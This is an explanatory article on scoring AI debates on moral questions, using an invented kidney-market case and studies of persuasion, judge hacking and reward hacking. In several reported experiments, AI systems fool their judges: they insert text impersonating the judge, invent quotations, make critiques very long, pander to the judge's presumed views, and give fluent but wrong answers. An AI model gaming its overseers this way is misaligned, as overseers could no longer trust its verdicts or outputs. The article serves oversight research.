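# What Human Judges Should Reward in AI Debates on Ethical Questions

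## How an AI debate is scored, and what is missing when the question is moral

AI debate is a procedure for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, usually a person, whose decision rewards one system and penalizes the other. Researchers devised it to address a problem they call scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems largely on people's ratings of the systems' output, but those ratings are of little use when the output is too complicated for the raters to assess. In a debate, each system has an incentive to find flaws in the other's answer, and it might point out ones the judge would miss alone.

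Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which describes it as a game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximizing its own chance of winning. In this original design the two may give the same answer, though most later experiments assign them opposite ones.

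The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of considerations. The hope is that two strong opponents will go straight to the ones that matter, much as a single game between two Go professionals gives an amateur some idea of which player is better.

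The model trains by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. It argues both sides of many debates, and after each one the training algorithm makes it more likely to produce the kinds of statement that won and less likely to produce the kinds that lost. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict human decisions, to judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask a question and take the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

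The 2018 paper gives this example of what to tell the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Whether this instruction leads to honest debate depends on the paper's central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is right, a liar loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

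### Scores, consultants and the answer key

Researchers have to convert a judge's decision into a number before they can use it for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had an AI judge vote eight times on each debate. If six votes went to one debater, that debater received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges for a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and gave each debater the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. If the judge's final credence in one debater's answer is 0.8, that debater receives −0.32 and the other −2.32.

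The two formulas reward different behavior. Suppose a debater who is losing badly raises the judge's credence in its answer from 0.01 to 0.05. If the reward were the credence itself, the debater would gain 0.04. Under the logarithm it gains 2.32, which gives it a strong incentive to plant a little doubt in a confident judge.

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opposing argument. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and intended it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings, which can teach a system to sound truthful without being truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes everyday chatbot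 use as having the same structure, since one model argues for one answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

This kind of consultancy is arguably too easy to beat, because a consultant who must defend an answer it would never have given is bound to be a bad adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer. Adding a critic still helped weaker AI judges in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

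All these comparisons depend on an answer key, an independent record of the correct answers that researchers can check verdicts against. In the 2018 paper's one experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Michael and colleagues used reading questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters, and its human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help.

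Debate looks good in experiments where the judge can't see the source text, because the debaters can show the judge the missing passage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden texts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people to judge questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance, while consultancy produced no improvement.

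An answer key is most useful for checking whether more persuasive arguments make judges more accurate. A win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer, can be computed without knowing which answers are correct. Khan and colleagues raised win rates by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. This made AI judges more accurate when it was done for debaters, but less accurate when it was done for consultants. The arguments became more convincing in both cases, so without the key nobody could have told in which case accuracy had improved.

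### Facts, values and the missing key

The kidney case is an invented debate that shows what changes when the question is moral. Two AI systems argue about whether a country should let living people sell one of their kidneys in a regulated market. Debater A argues for allowing it, and Debater B argues against.

Some of the debaters' premises are factual. Debater A might assert that payment would increase the number of transplants, and Debater B that sellers end up in worse health than unpaid donors. Researchers could count the transplants or follow up the sellers, and so show that a judge had believed a false claim. Other premises are value judgments, for example that a desperate person's consent does not make such a sale fair, or that saving a life matters more than keeping the body out of commerce. Researchers can check whether a debater applies these consistently, or find out how many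 people accept them, but neither result would establish the correct answer. The conclusion needs at least one value judgment, so two judges who agree on every fact can still disagree about the market.

The division is rougher in practice. Irving and Askell (2019) say in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that values are too entangled with facts to separate cleanly when building a model. Debater B would surely use the word "exploitation", for example, which both describes a transaction and condemns it. Some factual premises are also hard to check, such as a forecast about a market that doesn't exist yet. So judges can usually, but not always, check the factual part of a moral question, and they can hardly ever check the value part.

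A controversial question can still have an answer key. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited judges with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and could still score every verdict against the facts. Saying that moral questions lack an answer key does not assume that there are no moral truths. Irving and Askell leave open whether moral truths exist and note that, either way, a universal, objective sense of "good" is not yet available to train on.

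They also explain that debate is for questions with no other source of truth, since developers could train directly on such a source if they had one. Without one, though, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving suggested two partial substitutes for moral questions. One is to use a case where part of the answer is beyond serious dispute. Given two résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds Black or white, researchers may not know whether the applicant deserves a callback, but they know that the name should not matter, so a debater who wins by exploiting it has exposed a failure. The other is to find two experts who agree and have one argue the opposite.

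Both are useful but limited. The first catches only the failings that researchers already know to look for. The second treats agreement between experts as truth, and such agreement is hard to find on kidney markets. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on moral dilemmas in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, and they could report who won but not whether the judge was right.

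### What a criterion is

Someone therefore has to decide what the score should track. A criterion is the rule that turns a debate and the judge's reactions to it into a reward for each debater. As a function,

C(T, J) = (r_A, r_B),

where T is the transcript, J is everything researchers record about the judge's reactions, and r_A and r_B are the rewards. J can be a bare choice of winner, as in 2018. It can also include credences from before and after the debate, marks for particular arguments, or an opinion given weeks later. Some criteria need a further input, the answers that other people give to the same question.

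The criterion determines how the debaters are rewarded, which is separate from what anyone should believe about selling kidneys. Irving drew this distinction in the same interview with an analogy to Go. Within a game, each player only tries to win, but over many games the community of players learns which moves are best. In the 2018 design, one judgment determines both the reward and the belief, because the winner is rewarded and the winner's answer is accepted. Other designs can separate the two. For example, a judge could reward Debater B for an honest concession and still conclude that the market should be legal. The separation is never complete, however, because the trained model will later answer questions on its own and will tend to give the kind of answer that training rewarded.

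### Why imperfect criteria invite gaming

Gaming means raising one's score under a criterion without providing what the criterion was meant to reward. A debater can learn to do this without any malice, because training favors high scores, whatever produces them. A statement's score can be written as s = q + e, where q is the quality the designers want and e is the judge's error, so a high s can come from either. If q and e are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winning statement's lead over a typical one is error. If errors can be far more extreme than quality, as when some trick convinces the judge nearly every time, the top scores come almost entirely from e. A weak debater seldom finds such a trick, but a strong one with millions of attempts probably will.

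Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. They used the answer key only to measure the results. With no opponent, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. Among other things, it learned to insert passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. Adding a trained critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak of about 75%. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 73%.

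But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, its critiques grew long, and it won almost every time because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking, the exploitation of a judge's predictable errors, unless designers restrict the players.

Without the answer key, that experiment would show only a rising reward, which would look like success. Kenton and colleagues add that questions of value may be harder still, since without an "objective truth anchor" an AI judge may struggle to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when every statement in a debate is true and the verdict is correct, the choice and framing of evidence can still steer what the judge comes to think.

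### The numbers of the kidney case

Different criteria can reward the same debate in opposite ways. The following figures for the kidney case show this, though both the figures and the debate are invented. Each credence is in the claim that the market should be permitted.

| | |
|---|---|
| Debater A (for permission) | concedes nothing, states a credence of 0.9 |
| Debater B (against permission) | concedes one point, states a credence of 0.4 |
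| Judge before the debate | 0.30 |
| Judge just after the debate | 0.60 |
| Judge three weeks later | 0.45 |
| 100 people who later deliberate | 40 would permit the market; everyone had predicted 25 |

Debater A wins if the judge names a winner on the day, since 0.60 is above one half, but Debater B wins on the same transcript if the judge waits three weeks. A criterion could also be based on how the two argued instead of on the verdict. Debater B conceded points and claimed only moderate confidence, while Debater A did neither. Or it could be based on the answers of the hundred people, more of whom favored the market than anyone had expected. A criterion can therefore score the judge's state of mind, the debaters' conduct, or the fit with other people's answers.

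## Rewarding the verdict the judge reaches

The simplest criterion keeps the 2018 design and rewards the debater whose answer the judge accepts. Designers can compute the reward in three ways, and the choice affects debaters' incentives. Below, p₀ is the judge's credence in Debater A's answer before the debate, and p₁ is the credence just after it.

With a win reward, Debater A gets 1 if the judge picks its answer and 0 otherwise, and Debater B gets the reverse. With a credence reward, A gets p₁ and B gets 1 − p₁. A shift reward depends on how far the judge moved:

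r_A = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)), and r_B = −r_A.

The odds on the answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the kidney case, the judge's credence rose from 0.30 to 0.60, so Debater A wins outright and gets a reward of 1. Debater A's credence reward is 0.60, and its shift reward is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.405 + 0.847 ≈ 1.25. Debater B's shift reward is −1.25.

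All three versions favor Debater A here, but they would give conflicting results for other judges. If the judge had started at 0.80 and dropped to 0.60, Debater A would still win and receive 0.60, but its shift reward would be −0.98. If the judge had only risen from 0.30 to 0.45, Debater A would lose the debate but earn a shift reward of 0.65.

The reward uses log-odds instead of the plain difference between the two credences because of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, which multiplies the old odds by a number that expresses the strength of the evidence. The kidney judge's odds rose from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5, whose logarithm is 1.25. A judge who moved from 0.60 to 0.84 would have given the arguments the same weight. It is less clear what "evidence" means for a value judgment, but the formula still measures how seriously the judge took the debate, whatever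 the judge's starting credence. A judge who reports complete certainty produces an infinite reward, so designers have to limit credences to a range, say 0.01 to 0.99.

Subtracting the judge's starting credence, p₀, doesn't affect what a debater should say once the sides are fixed, because p₀ is set before anyone speaks, but it matters when debaters choose their sides. The judge in the kidney case starts with a credence of 0.70 against the market. A debater who took that side and did not change the judge's credence would receive 0.70 under the credence reward and zero under the shift reward.

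### Why the verdict might deserve the reward

The main argument for all three versions is that they let the judge decide what matters, because the score follows the verdict. A judge who thinks that exploitation outweighs the lives saved can find against the market, and the reward will reflect that. If developers scored moral arguments by a rulebook instead, their own view of good moral reasoning would enter the training.

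The criterion also requires no theory of good argument. People are often surer that a conclusion is wrong than about which step in the argument led to it, and a judge who has to fill in a marking scheme may reward an argument whose conclusion they reject. Verdicts are also easy to collect, since the judge reports one or two numbers per debate.

Even if a verdict is only an opinion, it can be the product of careful thought. Moral philosophers have a well-known account of what such thought involves, which the political philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and it consists of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree.

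Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, the moral judgments a person makes when informed enough to get the matter right, calm enough to think about it, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would explain those judgments. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the principles have to fit the initial judgments with only small corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls endorsed, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as economics or psychology. The person may revise any of the initial judgments.

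Suppose the kidney judge starts out believing firmly that buying a kidney from a desperate person is unfair. When asked for a principle, the judge says that payment is unfair whenever poverty drives someone to accept a serious risk. Debater A points out that this would also condemn paying people to work on deep-sea fishing boats, which the judge has always thought acceptable. The judge must now give up the principle, decide that the fishing jobs are unfair too, or restrict the principle to body parts and explain what is special about them. Debater B will presumably argue for the last option, and Debater A will ask for the explanation.

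Debate seems well suited to this kind of work. Rawls thought that ideally a person would consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, but he doubted that anyone could. Two capable debaters can at least supply many more principles and counterexamples than the judge would think of alone. If the judge then revises and reconciles their own views, rewarding the verdict means rewarding whatever helped the judge reach a considered position.

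### Reflection and last impressions

A judge could reach a verdict of 0.60 through that process or because of the last vivid paragraph they read, so designers need signs other than the number to tell which happened. A judge who has reached something like equilibrium should be able to state the principle behind the verdict and apply it to a new case, such as selling part of a liver or paying people to take part in risky drug trials. They should also be able to give the losing side's best point and explain why it did not prevail. The verdict should not depend on features of the debate that the judge would dismiss as irrelevant, such as who spoke last.

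Rawls's conditions exclude some verdicts, such as those of a judge with a relative on the transplant list. He also proposed discarding judgments made with hesitation, and a verdict of 0.60 is fairly hesitant. The win reward treats 0.60 the same as 0.99, which is one reason to prefer the other two versions. But the philosopher Joseph Raz objected to Rawls's proposal, arguing that a method meant to describe someone's moral outlook should not discard parts of it in advance.

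A more serious difficulty is that careful reflection may not lead to a single answer. Rawls accepted that the same person could reach different equilibria depending on their initial judgments and the course of their reflection. In a debate, the debaters largely set that course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2015 that the order and framing of cases swayed even professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a person who knows about such effects can correct for them. Running the same debate in both orders can help, but a judge reading a single transcript has little chance of noticing the problem. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased, context-sensitive judgment and contested values among five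 bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and both affect a reward based on moral verdicts.

### Moral dilemmas before an AI judge

Carro and colleagues published the experiment most relevant to this criterion in October 2025. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral scenarios. In one, a scientist realizes that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question several times. The researchers took each language model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every scenario on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

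The four models debated each other on these scenarios before a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In some debates, one debater first read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the debater's belief, and then chose which side to defend. For a model that put duty above retribution, for instance, the description might present the judge as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. After reading such a description, the models often abandoned their own position for the side the judge seemed likely to favor, which they rarely did without one. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage the switch. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they faced no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

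Speaking order mattered a great deal. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can answer the first within the same round and also has the last word, so this result would be expected if the judge was partly responding to the last thing it read. Designers can avoid this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and then showing the judge the transcript in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in a second set of debates.

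All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, both in those simultaneous debates and in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central premise of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They treat arguing against one's own belief as a kind of lying, which lets them test the premise on questions without an answer key.

A less encouraging explanation is that the judge may have favored debaters who argued for what it already believed. Across the debates, it picked the same side of a given scenario about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued or how, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial part, though they did not measure those beliefs. The judge was a language model trained in much the same way as the debaters. If it tended to share their opinions,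 a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too, and would win more often even if honesty gave it no advantage.

The last finding makes the honest reading even harder to support. Carro and colleagues took pairs of arguments that one model had written on opposite sides of the same scenario, and asked another AI model, GPT-5-chat, which was better. It tended to prefer the argument that went against the writer's belief, rating it clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So the arguments that won debates were not the ones GPT-5-chat rated best. The researchers suggest that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as happens when people lie, but they don't know whether this applies to AI. An unpopular position may also need more support. Under either explanation, rewarding the verdict and rewarding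 argument quality would have trained these models in different directions.

None of this shows how people would judge the same debates. The judge was told to be objective and never played the characters in the descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that models will pander when they are given a description of the judge, but not whether pandering works. A human judge with a strong sense of duty, a religious commitment or a sick relative might respond quite differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Human and AI judges did differ on factual questions in the 2026 experiment with 507 human judges, where Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but gave most of the weaker AI judges no comparable benefit.

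### How far AI can move a human judge

If the reward follows the verdict, it matters how easily AI can change people's verdicts for reasons unrelated to the merits. The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Participants rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

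The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for results. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Professional canvassers did worse, trailing the AI systems by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader.

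This outcome, the change in agreement from before a conversation to after it, is very close to what a shift reward measures. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups they compared, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect that claims were made up when more of them were false. A debater trained on such verdicts would learn to make many claims and have little reason to check them.

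A field experiment from November 2026 looks more reassuring at first, because a chatbot's covert persuasion had little effect on people's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation on the same topic shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

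The hidden campaign failed largely because users saw so little of it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, the mentions were short, and 40% of users never saw one. The users it did reach moved only a little more. A debate judge, by contrast, has agreed to read sustained argument on one question, so the figure of 0.36 is more relevant to debate. Knowing that the debaters are trying to win doesn't help judges much either, since participants in the open conversation recognized very clearly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and were still moved by it.

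Both studies paired one AI system with one person, which makes them closer to consultancy than to debate. They also concern policy attitudes, which mix facts and values much as the kidney case does. They show that an AI system with no opponent can shift those attitudes substantially, and that the size of the shift is weak evidence of whether the system's claims were true.

### Pandering and judge hacking

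A debater can exploit a verdict-based reward by pandering, or fitting its case to what the judge already thinks. It can argue for the judge's own answer if it is free to choose, and it can still choose the framing if the designers assign the sides. Debater A might defend the kidney market to one judge by appealing to ownership of one's body, and to another by saying it helps the poor. Debater B might talk about the sanctity of the body to a religious judge and about inequality to a socialist.

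It is hard to say exactly when this becomes objectionable. Reflective equilibrium begins from the judge's own convictions, so a debater who appeals to them is doing what the method requires. The appeal becomes a problem when the debater avoids considerations that would challenge those convictions. An appeal to bodily ownership can begin a serious argument, but a debater who knows that the judge also objects to selling organs abroad, and doesn't mention the conflict, is helping the judge avoid reflection. The shift reward removes the advantage of joining the side the judge already favors, but it does not discourage selective framing.

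Judge hacking, by contrast, exploits the judge's mistakes, and it can occur even when the judge has no stake or prior opinion. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge, which did not see the correct answers, accepted their solutions. One judge accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers at the start of training and 91% at the end, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With another judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy stayed at about a third, so the collapse was due to the judge.

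Better judges limited the damage. With the best judge of the smaller model's answers, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy held steady. But even this judge accepted a solution from the larger model that was correct until the final line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The solution contained no obvious trick. Training had favored fluent solutions that happened to be wrong. A moral argument could easily go wrong in the same way, with a plausible last step that does not follow.

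### Whether an opponent exposes the trick

Supporters of debate can reply that Wang's models had no opponent. A second debater could have pointed out that the numbers add up to 41. Each debater has a reason to expose any trick of the other's that works on the judge, so tricks should stop succeeding once both debaters are good enough.

The best test of this reply so far is an experiment that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. As described earlier, a model trained without a critic learned to fool its judge, while a model trained with one kept its accuracy. The experiment used mathematics problems with checkable answers. A single model played both parts, proposing a solution as Alice and criticizing it as Bob, each time after private reasoning that the judge could not see. The researchers never updated the judge, and they split the reward according to its votes,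 which makes this a version of the win reward.

Bob's presence clearly helped. Without him, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Adding him closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's votes alone and training on the correct answers. Imperfect exposure was enough for this result, as long as it made honest solutions earn more reward than false ones.

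One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but he conceded often early in training and rarely by the end, because the reward favored attacking. He found some genuine gaps, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short responses, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily fooled the judge. Although Alice partly used her replies to shout back in capital letters, letting her reply made the judge more reliable again.

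In their summary, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. They accept that he may lie, because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. This is reasonable for mathematics, where the aim is a correct solution and Bob is just a means of getting one. It is less suitable for the kidney case, because the two debaters argue for opposite answers and a user may well want to read both. Even if the user sees only an opening answer, training will have shaped it to survive the attacks that work on the judge, including unfair ones.

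The checkable answers also helped the researchers set the debate rules. When Bob had no word limit and won nearly every debate, they could see that Alice's accuracy had collapsed, and they settled on limits of up to 150 words. If Debater B won nearly every debate about kidney markets, designers could not tell whether B had found a trick or had the better case. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth on tasks like this, but on a moral question that would mean checking one verdict against another.

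How well the reply works probably depends on the trick. If Debater A invents a statistic about transplant waiting lists, Debater B can challenge it, and a judge with access to the source can see who is right. If Debater A makes twenty doubtful claims, B may not have room to answer them, since refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. A word limit should help with this, and the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that shorter, slower messages removed AI's persuasive advantage is consistent with this. But a limit also leaves less room for subtle objections.

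Pandering is the hardest case for the reply. To expose it, Debater B would have to tell the judge that Debater A was flattering their convictions, which implies that those convictions might be wrong. That message is unpopular, and B could do better by flattering a different conviction. A debater exposes a trick only when doing so wins more votes than using another trick would, so B may have no incentive to expose pandering.

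Designers can make pandering harder by hiding the judge's identity from the debaters. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, models that were given no information about the judge rarely abandoned their own position. But those models had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. A model trained on thousands of verdicts will learn what the judges tend to believe, even without a description of any of them. If most judges start at 0.30, like the kidney judge, the model can learn to open with the case against the market before considering any argument for it.

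## Rewarding the verdict that lasts: delayed, repeated and group judging

A designer who distrusts a judge's first verdict can collect more than one. Asking the same judge again after a few weeks should filter out the effects of mood, fatigue and whoever spoke last. Asking in new words or a new order should expose verdicts that depend on the phrasing. Having several judges vote or talk the case over should reduce the effect of any one person's quirks.

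### Asking the same judge twice

A delayed reward uses the judge's credence at a later date instead of the credence just after the debate. In the kidney case, the judge's credence in permitting the market falls from 0.60 to 0.45 over three weeks, so the win reward now goes to Debater B. The shift reward still favors Debater A, who earns ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.20 + 0.85 ≈ 0.65, about half the original 1.25.

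Rewarding the share of the shift that survives, here 52%, would give a perfect score to a debater who moved the judge only from 0.30 to 0.31, if the judge stayed there.

The second question can also be the opposite of the first, such as "Should the law forbid people to sell a kidney?" after "Should the law allow people to sell a kidney?" A judge with a credence of 0.60 in "yes" to the first should have 0.40 in "yes" to the second. A judge who gives 0.60 to both is responding to the wording. If the designer converts the second answer to 0.40 for permission and averages the two in log-odds, the result is 0.50 and neither debater wins.

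The wording of a moral question can change the same person's answer. Earlier experiments gave different wordings to different groups, so they could not show how far any individual's answers shift. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four kinds of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A judge who sees both versions in one sitting may make the answers match, so spacing the versions out or giving them to different judges is better.

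### How steady moral judgments are without a debate

Some of the kidney judge's change of mind might have happened anyway, because people change their answers to moral questions even when nobody argues with them. In a 2023 study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people three times, 6 to 8 days apart, about the same dilemmas, in which an agent can sacrifice some people to save others. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 8% and 20% of participants switched between saying that the agent should and should not make the sacrifice.

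Boerstler and colleagues then ran a similar test, asking who should receive a kidney rather than whether kidneys should be sold. Participants chose between two invented patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. In the larger of two studies, the 52 people who answered enough questions almost never changed their choice on the easy pairs, but they departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time on the three controversial pairs.

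Carelessness does not explain this well, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities. Moral questions worth debating are likely to be close calls too, so debate judges may be less consistent than survey averages suggest. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar range, 6–20%, among 404 people.

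These figures set a noise floor for delayed rewards, which is how often a designer should expect a judge's two verdicts to differ when nothing relevant has happened between them. Suppose a judge gives their usual answer with probability 0.86 each time. The probability that one answer is the usual one and the other is not is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24. Some participants were perfectly steady and others close to random, which lowers the average to about 0.20. So if 25% of judges reverse their verdict in the three weeks after a debate, only about 5 of those percentage points suggest that the debate's effect faded. To find the floor for their own question, designers need a control group of judges who give two verdicts three weeks apart without reading a debate.

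The floor matters even more for the shift reward, because the effect of the debate shrinks over time while the noise does not. If each reported log-odds contains an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two reports has standard deviation σ√2, whether the second report comes after an hour or after three weeks. If σ = 0.5, a judge whose real credence is 0.50 will often report anything from 0.38 to 0.62. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.71, which is larger than the kidney judge's remaining shift of 0.65. Averaging over many judges reduces the noise, but the number required grows with the square of the factor by which the shift shrinks. The kidney judge's shift fell from 1.25 to 0.65, a factor of about 1.9, so the delayed reward needs nearly four times as many judges to be as informative as the immediate one.

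Not every changed answer is an error, however. In the interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more and more on the one feature they cared about most. These participants may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they thought. Neither a record of choices nor a delayed reward can show which explanation is right.

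### How long AI-induced changes of mind last

The effects of talking to an AI system can last for months, but how much of the effect remains varies widely. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

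Changes in political opinion have proved less durable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants from the British policy experiments published that year. This was 5 to 10 months after the participants' conversations. The AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

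The kidney judge's three weeks are near the short end of this range. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had people discuss an assigned issue with a persuasive chatbot. Three weeks later, a political effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained.

A long delay would change what the reward measures. About 14% of the AI systems' effect remained at the September follow-up. If the kidney judge's log-odds decayed at the same rate, their credence would end up at about 0.34, barely above the 0.30 they started with. To win a delayed verdict from this judge, Debater A would have to push the credence above 0.99 on the day of the debate. A delayed win reward therefore mostly rewards whichever side the judge already favored, which makes pandering more attractive. A delayed shift reward avoids this, but with a drop from 12.9 points to 1.9, designers would need about 46 times as many judges for the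 same precision. Delays of days or weeks look more practical than delays of months.

### Why a lasting change may not be a reasonable one

The case for waiting depends on bad persuasion fading faster than good persuasion. Some psychology supports this, since attitudes that people change without much thought tend to be less persistent than those they change after careful evaluation. But in the British experiments, the AI systems kept 14% of their effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues might have expected the AI systems' influence to fade faster, because the systems sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people little chance to think of replies. The comparison is rough because both remainders are small, but it doesn't support the idea that time removes shallow persuasion.

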